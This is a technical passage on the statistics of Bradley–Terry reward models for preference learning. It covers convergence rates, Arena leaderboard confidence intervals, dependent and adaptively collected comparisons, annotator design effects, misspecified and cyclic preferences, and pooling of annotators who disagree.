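Adding items slows convergence even in a favourable design. If annotators compare every pair of $m$ equally good items once, there are $n = m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, and the effective resistance gives a standard error of $\sqrt{8/m}$ for each score difference. This error is 0.28 with 100 items and 4,950 comparisons, and 0.20 with 200 items and 19,900 comparisons. Four times as many comparisons reduce the error by a factor of about 1.4 rather than 2, because there are 100 more scores to estimate. The error therefore shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$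 rather than $n^{-1/2}$.

Annotators do not have to compare every pair. Suppose there are $m$ items and each pair is chosen for comparison independently, with a probability that can vary between pairs but is at least $p$. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* proves that the largest error over all pairs goes to zero if $mp$ grows faster than $(\log m)^2$. This condition is stricter than connectivity by a factor of $\log m$, since a random graph in which all pairs have the same probability $p$ becomes connected once $mp$ exceeds about $\log m$. For 1,000 items, $\log m$ is about 7 and $(\log m)^2$ is about 48.

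If the number of comparisons per item stays fixed, the estimate can converge to the wrong value even though the model is correct. Suppose annotators compare each new item once with a reference item A and once with a reference item B, and we want the difference $\delta = r(A)-r(B)$. We leave out the new items that win or lose both comparisons, because their estimated scores are infinite. Every remaining item has one win and one loss, so its estimated score lies halfway between those of A and B. The fitted model therefore gives A a probability of $\sigma(\hat\delta/2)$ of beating that item.

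Among these remaining items, the true probability that A was the one that won is $\sigma(\delta)$, whatever the item's own score. Maximum likelihood matches the two probabilities as items accumulate, so

$$\sigma(\hat\delta/2) \to \sigma(\delta), \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \hat\delta \to 2\delta.$$

If A beats B 75% of the time, the fitted model's estimate of that probability converges to 90%. Statisticians call this the incidental-parameter problem. Each new item adds only two comparisons and its own parameter, so that parameter is estimated poorly, and the resulting bias does not average out as items are added.

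More comparisons per item reduce the bias. The October 2026 paper on general graphs studies the same design, but with each new item compared $\ell$ times with A and $\ell$ times with B, where $\ell$ grows faster than $(\log m)^2$. In the bound for the difference between A and B, the resistance term shrinks as $m$ or $\ell$ grows. The second term is of order $(\log m)^2/\ell$, so adding items without adding comparisons per item does not reduce it.

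### Chatbot rankings

Public rankings of chatbots are much closer to the classical setting of few parameters and many comparisons. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, users submit a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena (2026) reports more than 5 million votes in total.

Each vote compares two models, so if 5 million votes were spread evenly over 300 models, each model would be in about 33,000 votes. If two of these models are evenly matched with their opponents, the standard error of their score difference is about 0.015. A 95% interval for the probability that one beats the other then extends about 0.8 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

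LMArena used to compute its intervals with the bootstrap. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that in July 2025 it switched to a closed formula based on the central limit theorem for M-estimators, after finding that the two methods gave nearly identical intervals. LMArena later published the code behind all its leaderboards, which fits a Bradley–Terry model and uses the closed formula. The changelog's entries from May to late October 2026 record no return to the bootstrap.

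The July 2025 update also began weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how common its kind is, so that models with fewer votes are represented equally. LMArena notes that this widens the confidence intervals. Suppose 90% of a model's battles are against one opponent and 10% against another, and both opponents are equally strong and have known scores. Giving the two groups equal total weight makes the standard error of the model's score about 67% larger. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, weighting would reduce precision without any benefit, since the weighted and unweighted estimates would converge to the same scores. Weighting can help only if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, since the limit then depends on which pairs they compare.

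Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a further change in May 2026, when the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. In these battles, users favoured the chatbot on the left and chatbots from the organisation whose models had given the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena added a feature for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit. The fitted model is then linear, with one free score per chatbot and a few shared weights, so the conditions for linear rewards apply to it.

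Arena turns scores into ranks by reporting the range of positions each model could have. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the lower end of its own. Even if every assumption held, about 15 of 300 separate 95% intervals would miss the true score on average, so the ranges do not jointly have 95% coverage. For two models chosen in advance, though, requiring their intervals not to overlap is usually stricter than testing their score difference directly.

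Developers can also exploit the random error in the scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses theory and simulations calibrated to Arena's data to analyse when a developer gains from submitting several near-copies of one model. With 3,000 votes against well-measured, evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 0.037, and the best of ten identical copies would score about 0.056 too high on average. The usual interval for the winning copy is therefore centred too high, because the formula does not account for choosing the model by its score. This advantage disappears as votes accumulate.

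## What changes when the comparisons are not independent?

An M-estimator can still converge when comparisons depend on one another, but the usual standard errors can be far too small. Suppose a developer stores each of 5,000 answers twice. The average loss over the 10,000 records equals the average over the 5,000 answers, so the estimate doesn't change and remains consistent. But the standard formula assumes 10,000 independent comparisons, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

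The consistency proofs use independence only to obtain a law of large numbers. If $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on comparison $i$, the variance of the sample criterion at a fixed parameter is

$$\operatorname{Var} L_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n \operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell_i(\theta),\ell_j(\theta)\big).$$

If each comparison correlates with at most a fixed number of others, the variance of the average loss still shrinks like $1/n$. For a linear Bradley–Terry reward, the convexity argument then gives consistency, as in the independent case.

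In the sandwich variance, $H$ also stays the same, because it averages over single comparisons. But $G$ now has to include the covariances between the gradients of different comparisons, which the usual formula leaves out. If the data fall into independent groups, called clusters, one can estimate $G$ by adding up the gradients $s_i$ within each cluster before multiplying:

$$\hat G = \frac1n\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in c}s_i\Big)^{\!\top}.$$

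*RankJudge* (2026), which generates benchmarks for language-model judges, reports standard errors of this kind for a Bradley–Terry fit, clustered by pair.

### Rankings split into pairs

A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons. Six separate yes-or-no answers have 64 possible combinations, but only 24 are consistent with a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking of four therefore carries at most $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits of information rather than 6. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons but carries at most 18.5 bits.

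The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The annotator picks the best response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. For a ranking $y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K$,

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K}e^{r(x,y_k)}}.$$

A developer can maximise this full ranking likelihood or, as was done for InstructGPT, split each ranking into pairs and add up their Bradley–Terry losses. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that one response ranks above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, whatever the other responses are. The true rewards therefore minimise the expected loss on every pair. They also minimise the expected total, because expectations add up even when the pairs are dependent. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based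 estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, prove this when each item has its own free score and the comparisons connect all the items.

Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimators converge for linear rewards. Their error bound for the split version has the same form as the bound for independent pairs, except that $n$ counts rankings instead of pairs. The bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of $K^2$, which they attribute to a loose analysis. In large samples the full likelihood is more efficient, and its variance is the inverse of its information matrix. The split version needs the sandwich variance because the pairs from one ranking share the same random choices. For example, if responses A, B and C are equally good, A beats both B and C in a third of rankings, but would do so only a quarter of the time if the pairs were judged independently.

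When all responses are equally good, the correct variance of the split estimator is $(K+1)/3$ times the variance calculated as if the pairs were independent. The table gives the standard error of the difference between two scores after 1,000 rankings of the same $K$ responses.

| Responses ranked | Split, pairs treated as independent | Split, correct formula | Full ranking likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
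| 4 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| 9 | 0.030 | 0.054 | 0.051 |

A ranking of nine responses splits into 36 pairwise comparisons, but it carries only as much information as about 10.8 independent comparisons when analyzed as pairs, or about 12.3 when analyzed with the full likelihood. A 95% interval that ignores this dependence would contain the true difference only about 72% of the time.

Splitting the rankings loses little precision here. In simulations, Han and Xu also found that the split estimator's standard deviation was only slightly larger than the full-likelihood estimator's. Zhu and colleagues simulated up to 500 rankings with three random features and found a gap between the two estimators that was wider for nine responses than for four. Uncertainty also takes less computation to calculate with the split version. According to Han and Xu, its variance formula involves at most three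 items at a time, while the full likelihood's formula runs over all orderings. For rankings of eight items, the full calculation therefore takes 720 times as much computation.

Dependence also affects training. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model overfits if the pairs from one ranking are scattered through the dataset. Developers typically put all the pairs for a prompt in one batch and average their losses. A pair from a ranking of nine responses then counts a sixth as much as a pair from a ranking of four. If all the responses have equal rewards, counting it half as much would give the most precise estimate, but that weighting is chosen for precision rather than to prevent overfitting.

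Another option is to use only pairs that share no response. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) does this because such pairs are independent under Plackett–Luce. The ordinary formula then works, but a ranking of four responses gives only two comparisons.

Splitting rankings into pairs can fail when annotators give only part of a ranking. Suppose they see three responses and mark the worst, and the developer records that the other two beat it. Let B and C be equally good, and let A's true odds of beating either one be 3 to 1. Under Plackett–Luce, A comes last 10% of the time and B 45% of the time. The recorded odds for A over B are therefore 4.5 to 1, and the estimated reward difference converges to 1.50 instead of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. This happens because whether a pair enters the data depends on which response won. *Data-driven Rank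 Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) reports more generally that using all available pairs from partial rankings with equal weight can leave an error that more data does not remove.

Filtering can have a similar effect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, collected three to five annotations per sample, kept the three that agreed most, and averaged them. It also dropped samples where those three still disagreed widely. In a simplified version with five yes-or-no answers, the three that agree most always match the majority. If each annotator prefers A with probability 0.75, the majority prefers A about 90% of the time. A reward model fitted to the filtered labels would converge to a reward difference of about 2.16, which describes majorities of five rather than individual choices.

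### Many answers from few annotators

People differ in their tastes, so one annotator's answers tend to resemble each other. If an annotator gives $m$ answers whose gradients each have variance $v$ and correlate with each other at $\rho$, the variance of their sum is

$$mv + m(m-1)\rho v = mv\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor $1+(m-1)\rho$ is called the design effect. Dividing the number of comparisons by it gives the number of independent comparisons that would carry the same information.

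Suppose 50 annotators make 1,000 comparisons each, with a within-annotator correlation of 0.02. The design effect is $1 + 999 \times 0.02 \approx 21$, so the 50,000 comparisons carry as much information as about 2,400 independent ones. Small differences between annotators can produce this correlation. Suppose every comparison is between a long answer and a short one, and each annotator has a personal probability of preferring the long one. If these probabilities average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.06, the correlation is about 0.02. The standard error of the reward for length is then 0.047, while the usual formula, which assumes independence, gives 0.010.

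More answers from the same people barely help. As $m$ grows, the equivalent number of independent comparisons approaches the number of annotators divided by $\rho$, which is 2,500 here. The estimate still converges, but to a value that describes these 50 annotators and typically differs by about 0.046 from the value for the population they came from. If the developer only wants these 50 people's preferences, the smaller standard error is nearly right.

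Published datasets vary widely in their number of annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 189 annotators for MultiPref, with about 225 examples each, and roughly 1,000 for HelpSteer2, with about 75 each. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports 227 annotators for MultiPref. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has 3,603 annotators from five countries, who made a median of 67 comparisons each. The table assumes a correlation of 0.02 throughout and equal workloads in the third and fourth columns. The true correlations probably differ between datasets.

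| Dataset | Annotators | Answers per annotator | Equivalent independent answers | Limit with unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | about 830 rankings | 1,900 rankings | 2,000 rankings |
| MultiPref | 189 or 227 | 225 or 184 | 7,700 or 9,000 | 9,500 or 11,400 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 1,000 | 75 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | median 67 | not calculated | 180,000 |

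Community Alignment has a long tail of annotators who contributed far more than the median, which increases the design effect. When workloads differ, $m$ in the formula becomes the sum of the squared workloads divided by the total number of comparisons. If 90 annotators make 50 comparisons each and 10 make 450 each, the average workload is 90, but $m$ is 250. With $\rho = 0.02$, the design effect is 6.0, compared with 2.8 if every annotator made 90 comparisons.

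The correlation also depends on which reward difference is being estimated. It may be close to zero for factual accuracy, if annotators weigh accuracy similarly, and much larger for tone. Having two annotators judge the same pair doesn't necessarily add this kind of dependence. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and each pair goes to annotators drawn at random, their choices deviate independently from the true probability.

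Clustering by annotator gives the right standard errors when there are many annotators, but it fails when there are fewer annotators than features. With 50 annotators and 1,000 features, $\hat G$ is a sum of 50 matrices of rank one, so it wrongly implies zero uncertainty in at least 950 directions. Drawing whole annotators at random shows how results vary with the sample better than drawing single comparisons does. *ResponseRank* adds all of an annotator's comparisons together when it trains on part of MultiPref, because sampling single comparisons could leave only one or two per annotator.

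### Pairs chosen in the light of earlier answers

Developers often choose new comparisons based on the answers to earlier ones. They may ask annotators about the pairs where the reward model is least certain, or train the language model on early feedback and then collect comparisons of its new responses. This makes the comparisons dependent even if each annotator answers only once.

A martingale argument can replace independence. A martingale is a running total whose next step has an expected value of zero, given everything that has happened so far. Let $z_t$ be the feature difference between the two responses in comparison $t$, and let $c_t$ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the loss at the true weights is

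$$s_t = \big(\sigma(\theta_0^\top z_t)-c_t\big)\,z_t.$$

The developer may choose $z_t$ in any way based on the past. Once the pair is fixed, a correct model implies that the first response wins with probability $\sigma(\theta_0^\top z_t)$, so $\mathbb{E}[s_t \mid \text{past}, z_t] = 0$. For any earlier comparison $i < t$, $s_i$ is already part of the past, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i s_t^\top] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_i\,\mathbb{E}[s_t^\top \mid \text{past}]\big] = 0.$$

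The gradients are uncorrelated even though they are not independent. If no feature difference is longer than $D$, the mean squared length of the average gradient is at most $D^2/(4n)$, the same bound as for independent comparisons.

The argument requires that earlier answers don't help predict the next one once the pair is known. This fails if an annotator with personal tastes answers repeatedly, because earlier answers reveal those tastes.

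Besides a small gradient, consistency requires that the comparisons keep adding information about every weight. Suppose a rule drops any response that loses its first three comparisons. A response as good as its opponents has a one in eight chance of being dropped, and its estimated score then stays too low, however many comparisons the developer collects among other responses.

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, develop M-estimator theory for data collected by bandit algorithms, which use past outcomes to choose the next action. They prove consistency with a martingale law of large numbers. Normality is harder to prove because the martingale central limit theorem requires the accumulated variance to settle to a predictable value. If two options are equally good, an algorithm may favour one in some runs and the other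 in the rest, so the amount of information about each remains random.

In their simulations, which included logistic regression, 90% confidence regions from the unweighted estimates contained the true parameters much less than 90% of the time, and larger samples didn't help. They fix this by multiplying each loss by

$$W_t = \sqrt{\frac{\pi^{\text{sta}}(a_t)}{\pi_t(a_t)}},$$

where $\pi_t(a_t)$ is the probability with which the algorithm chose action $a_t$ and $\pi^{\text{sta}}$ is a fixed distribution set in advance. (Both may also depend on the context, such as the prompt.) The variance involves $W_t^2$, which cancels $\pi_t$ and leaves only the fixed distribution. The weighted regions had reliable coverage. But the method requires selection probabilities that are known and bounded away from zero. A rule that always picks the single most uncertain pair gives every other pair a probability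 of zero, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Such a rule can still have error bounds. *Adaptive Principal Component Regression with Applications to Panel Data* (2023) describes how martingale inequalities give bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once, which lets the developer stop at any time. Zhang and colleagues tested a bound of this type for linear regression and found it reliable but very conservative. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the current parameters to help choose new data, but it states its model for independent, identically distributed samples. Applying its bound to data collected this way would need a further argument.

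If the model is wrong, adaptive collection can change the limit. In the earlier example of a reward based on the number of correct facts, the weight converges to 0.82 when 10% of pairs differ by three facts and the rest by one. If the developer's rule raises that share to 50%, the weight converges to 0.45, even though nobody's preferences have changed. If the share depends on early answers, two runs of the same procedure can converge to different weights.

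The same problem can affect chatbot rankings. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes an algorithm for choosing which models to sample. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and votes between different sizes of one generation were 1.26 times as decisive. A sampling rule that matched similar models more often would therefore give these votes more influence and could shift the scores.

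The square-root weights don't keep the target fixed in this case, because the expected loss still depends on $\pi_t$. Weighting each loss by the full ratio $\pi^{\text{sta}}/\pi_t$ keeps it fixed, provided that the selection probabilities are known and positive, but it increases the variance. For example, if the fixed distribution gives some type of pair a probability of 0.5 but the rule chose it with probability 0.01, a single answer gets a weight of 50.

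## What does the estimate converge to when people do not choose as the model assumes?

When people don't choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the estimate still converges, but to the reward whose implied probabilities best fit annotators' choices on the pairs they compared. A model is misspecified if no parameter value reproduces the true preference probabilities. Its population criterion can still have a minimum, and the parameter value at that minimum is called the pseudo-true parameter. In 1967 Peter Huber proved that maximum likelihood estimates can converge to this parameter, with a normal limiting distribution. Halbert White developed the theory further in 1982.

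The general consistency and rate theorems in earlier sections still apply, but the standard errors now require the full sandwich variance.

### The best fit on the compared pairs

Let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and let $q$ be the probability that the reward model implies. The expected loss on this pair splits into two parts:

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

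The entropy $H(p)$ is the loss that remains when $q=p$. It is 0.562 in the example where A beats B 75% of the time. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if $q=p$ and positive otherwise.

Pukdee and colleagues average this over all pairs and obtain, when the two responses in a pair always differ,

$$L(r) = C + \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

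where $C$ doesn't depend on the reward and the expectation is over the comparison distribution. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss therefore projects the true preference probabilities onto the model, and each pair counts in proportion to how often annotators see it. This is why the weight on correct facts in an earlier example fell from 0.82 to 0.45 when the developer showed annotators a different mix of pairs.

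The divergence also penalises some errors much more than others. The penalty is about 13 times as large for predicting 99% when the truth is 95% as for predicting 55% when the truth is 51%, although both predictions are off by four percentage points.

For a linear reward with feature difference $z$, setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-\sigma(\theta^{*\top}z))\,z\big]=0.$$

If each response has its own free score, this condition means the fitted model predicts the correct expected number of wins for every response, though it can still be wrong about every individual pair.

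### When the Bradley–Terry model is exact

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model is exact on the compared pairs if and only if the odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$ equal $h(x,y)/h(x,y')$ for some positive function $h$. The reward is then $\log h$. For three responses A, B and C, this condition implies that the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A multiply to 1.

They also give a condition on how the data arise. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the preferred response comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected response comes independently from another distribution $p_-$. Then the Bradley–Terry model is exact, with

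$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

A developer can arrange this by drawing one response from a good generator and one from a bad generator, and labelling the first as preferred. Suppose the good generator gives a correct answer 60% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. Among pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one carries the "preferred" label with odds of

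$$\frac{0.6\times0.8}{0.4\times0.2}=6,$$

so the reward difference is $\ln 6\approx1.79$. This number describes the difference between the two generators, and no person has judged any of the answers.

Independence is sufficient for the model to fit exactly, but not necessary. When annotators only compare A with B, the winner determines the loser, so the two are completely dependent. The model still fits exactly, because some reward difference matches any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Pukdee and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the model is exact, some independent process would produce the same preference probabilities, even if the actual data arose differently. They treat strong dependence as a warning sign, for example when someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one. Showing that the model is wrong, however, requires finding odds that don't factor.

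### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. The three odds multiply to $1.5^3=3.375$ instead of 1, so no reward function fits all three pairs.

If annotators see the pairs equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, and the estimate converges to the same reward for all three. The model then predicts 50% for every pair. Its expected loss is 0.693, only 0.020 above the entropy, so the error is hard to detect from the average loss.

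If annotators never compare A with C, the other two pairs each give a reward difference of $\ln1.5\approx0.41$, and A ends up 0.81 above C. The model then gives A a 69% probability of beating C, while the true probability is 40%. The developer can't detect the error from the data, because the model fits both observed pairs perfectly. The table shows how the limit changes with the share of comparisons between A and C, when the rest are split equally between the other two pairs.

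| Share of comparisons between A and C | Limit of $r(A)-r(C)$ | Implied probability that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 | 69% |
| 10% | 0.43 | 61% |
| 33.3% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | −0.23 | 44% |

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou et al., 2025) cites studies from as early as 1954 as evidence that human preferences can be intransitive. But a population can have cyclic preferences even if every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then rank A above B. If everyone answers according to their own ranking 80% of the time, A beats B with probability $\frac23\times0.8+\frac13\times0.2=0.6$. B beats C and C beats A with the same probability.

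### A simulation with a correct and an incorrect model

Pukdee and colleagues tested whether a reward model converges to the pseudo-true reward. They used 16 random vectors as both prompts and responses. A small neural network turned each vector into an embedding. The true reward was the cosine similarity between the prompt and response embeddings, which lies between −1 and 1. They then trained a second network of the same shape on 128 to 131,072 comparisons, with 200 passes through the data and five random seeds.

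In one version, the Bradley–Terry model was correct. The other version shifted some wins around up to 20 cycles of three responses for each prompt, from B to A, from C to B and from A to C. Each response gained as many wins as it lost, and the frequency of each pair stayed the same, so by the gradient condition above, the pseudo-true reward was still the original reward, even though the model could no longer match the preference probabilities.

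The table gives the root-mean-square error in the reward and the mean absolute error in the preference probabilities.

| Comparisons | Reward error, correct model | Probability error, correct model | Reward error, incorrect model | Probability error, incorrect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.069 | 0.253 | 0.102 |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.069 | 0.245 | 0.100 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.054 | 0.210 | 0.092 |
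| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.043 | 0.150 | 0.081 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.029 | 0.103 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.028 | 0.073 | 0.066 |

The reward error falls in both versions, as the theory predicts. At the largest sample size, the reward error is lower with the incorrect model, but the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error. The probability error stays much higher with the incorrect model. Part of that error can't disappear, because even the pseudo-true reward gives the wrong probabilities around the cycles.

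The errors shrink far more slowly than the root-n rate. The number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1,024 from the smallest sample to the largest, but with the correct model the reward error falls by a factor of only 2.5, roughly as $n^{-0.13}$. At the root-n rate of $n^{-0.5}$, it would have fallen by a factor of 32, to 0.008. With the incorrect model the error falls slightly faster, roughly as $n^{-0.18}$, so misspecification doesn't explain the slow decline.

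One reason is that the errors start out small. If every prompt-response pair had its own free score, the asymptotic formula would predict a typical error of about 1.9 at 128 comparisons. The network's error is only 0.24, because cosine similarities must lie between −1 and 1. At this sample size, the limited range does more than the data to keep the error down, and quadrupling the data to 512 comparisons barely changes it.

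At 131,072 comparisons, the formula for free scores predicts an error of about 0.06. The network has less freedom than a table of free scores, so an exact minimiser should do at least as well, but the trained network's error with the correct model is 0.098. Imperfect optimisation may account for the gap, though Pukdee and colleagues didn't test this. The root-n rate requires the optimisation error to shrink like $1/n$, but the training used a fixed number of passes and one of three learning rates.

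The paper's error bound guarantees a rate of only $n^{-1/4}$ for a typical model class of fixed size, because it relies on the cruder of the two arguments for excess loss described earlier. The true rate may be faster. The simulation supports the claim about the limit, but its sample sizes and training procedure don't establish the asymptotic rate.

### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose 40% of people favour A over B by 5 units of reward, and 60% favour B over A by 2. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a randomly chosen person picks A is

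$$0.4\,\sigma(5)+0.6\,\sigma(-2)\approx0.469.$$

The average reward difference across people is $0.4\times5-0.6\times2=0.8$ in favour of A, but the pooled estimate converges to $\ln(0.469/0.531)\approx-0.12$, which favours B. Strengthening the minority's preference for A would barely change this limit, because each of them already picks A more than 99% of the time. If they favoured A by 10 instead of 5, the average would rise to 2.8, but the limit would still favour B by 0.11.

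With a single pair, the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes how often a random person chooses A. The pooled limit is wrong only as an estimate of the average reward difference. As with the wavering and divided annotators in the first section, one answer per person isn't enough to recover that average.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) adopts the average as its target on utilitarian grounds, citing a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Its units of utility come from the randomness in people's choices, so a person who answers very consistently counts as having strong preferences. Someone who doubts that consistency measures how much people care has less reason to object when the pooled estimate follows the majority.

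With many pairs, pooling usually makes the model misspecified as well, because an average of different logistic functions is generally not logistic. Aouad and colleagues work out the limit for a linear reward when the feature differences follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Let $\beta$ be the weight vector of a random person. The gradient condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z^\top\theta^*)\,z\big]=\mathbb{E}_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(z^\top\beta)\,z\big].$$

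For a normal $z$ with covariance $\Sigma$, Stein's identity turns $\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(z^\top\beta)z]$ into $\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma'(z^\top\beta)]\,\Sigma\beta$. Cancelling $\Sigma$ shows that $\theta^*$ points in the same direction as

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[w(\beta)\,\beta], \qquad w(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma'(z^\top\beta)\big].$$

The weight $w(\beta)$ is the average variance of the choices made by a person with weight vector $\beta$, so people who answer less predictably get more weight. For independent features with variance 1, $w(\beta)$ is 0.207 when $\beta$ has length 1 and 0.075 when it has length 5. Someone with preferences five times as strong therefore has only about 1.8 times the influence ($5 \times 0.075 / 0.207$).

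Under the formula, the influence of people with extremely strong preferences stops growing but doesn't vanish. As the length of $\beta$ grows, $w(\beta)$ falls in proportion to one over the length, so the product $w(\beta)\beta$ approaches a fixed length of about 0.4. The formula therefore doesn't support Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that such people have no influence in the limit.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose half of the annotators weight two such features by $(3,1)$ and the other half by $(-1,1)$. The average is $(1,1)$, but the pooled weights converge to a multiple of $(0.51,1)$, which gives the second feature about twice the weight of the first. This happens because the group that dislikes the first feature answers less predictably.

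### Modelling annotators' reliability

One response is to enlarge the model. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares one reward function but that some people follow it more reliably than others. An annotator with characteristics $u$, such as age or education, prefers the first response with probability

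$$\sigma\big(s(u)\,[r(x,y)-r(x,y')]\big),$$

where $s(u)$ measures reliability. Both the reward and the reliability are linear in known features. One part of $s$ has to be fixed in advance, because doubling the reliability and halving the rewards would leave every probability unchanged.

Ignoring differences in annotators' reliability can distort the estimated rewards considerably. Suppose half of the annotators answer at random and the other half follow a reward in which A is 3 above B and B is 3 above C. Across all annotators, A beats B 72.6% of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 74.9% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two rates would imply that A beats C 87.6% of the time. If annotators see all three pairs equally often, the estimate from the pooled data converges to rewards in the right order, but with neighbouring responses 0.71 apart instead of 3.

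The loss is convex in the reward weights when the reliability weights are fixed, and the other way round, but not in both together. Liu and colleagues therefore alternate gradient steps between the two. If the starting point is within a small enough distance $b$ of the truth, then after $T$ rounds the squared error is, with high probability, at most

$$\rho^T b^2+\frac{c\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\rho)\,n},$$

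where $0<\rho<1$ and $\delta$ is part of the allowed failure probability. The first term is the optimisation error and the second is the statistical error, so with enough rounds the parameter error is of order $n^{-1/2}$. If $T$ also grows fast enough relative to $\log n$, the estimate has the same normal limit as maximum likelihood.

The theorem requires a good starting point, enough variation in both sets of features, and only a weak interaction between them. It also assumes that the enlarged model is correct. In simulations that satisfied the model, nominal 95% intervals contained the true parameters between 94.8% and 95.8% of the time. With 600 comparisons, the intervals were too wide for precise estimates, averaging 1.26 in length when the true parameters were between 0.25 and 0.5.

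This approach suits people who share a goal but differ in care or expertise, rather than people who genuinely disagree. In the example where 40% favour A and 60% favour B, the model can fit both groups only by giving one of them a negative reliability, which Liu and colleagues interpret as non-expert or adversarial behaviour. The part of $s$ that the developer fixed in advance can determine which group gets the negative value. Liu and colleagues also treat consistent answers as a sign of reliability, whereas Aouad and colleagues treat them as a sign of strong preferences.

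### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep a single reward but replace the logistic loss with the number of comparisons that the reward orders wrongly. For a linear reward, minimizing this number gives Manski's maximum score estimator, so the method can recover only the direction of the average weight vector.

The key assumption is that people's deviations from the average are symmetric. Let $t$ be the average reward difference between two responses, and let $e$ be a random person's deviation from it. The probability that this person picks the first response is

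$$g(t)=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(t+e)].$$

If $e$ and $-e$ have the same distribution, then $g(0)=1/2$, because $\sigma(e)+\sigma(-e)=1$. Since $g$ is increasing, people choose the first response more than half the time exactly when $t$ is positive. The true average therefore orders every pair the way the majority does, and no other reward gives fewer errors in expectation.

The symmetry has to hold for differences between responses, but Aouad and colleagues state their general assumption for one response at a time. Suppose people's deviations for two responses are $(1,0)$, $(-1,1)$ or $(0,-1)$ with equal probability. Each response's deviations are symmetric, but the differences are 1, −2 and 1, so the first response wins 52.7% of the time even though the average rewards are equal. For linear rewards, Aouad and colleagues assume that the whole vector of deviations is symmetric, which rules out this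 case.

In the population with weights $(3,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, the deviations are symmetric, so the sign estimator converges to the correct direction, $(1,1)$. In the 40–60 example, the deviations are asymmetric because the minority is 4.2 above the average and the majority is 2.8 below it. The sign estimator then matches the majority's preference and ranks B first, as the pooled Bradley–Terry estimate does.

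For linear rewards, consistency also requires that feature differences have a continuous distribution with positive density around zero. Under further conditions, the angle between the estimated and true directions shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. One condition is that, in every direction, some people have weights close to the average. The population with two groups violates this condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that rate for it, even though the estimate is consistent.

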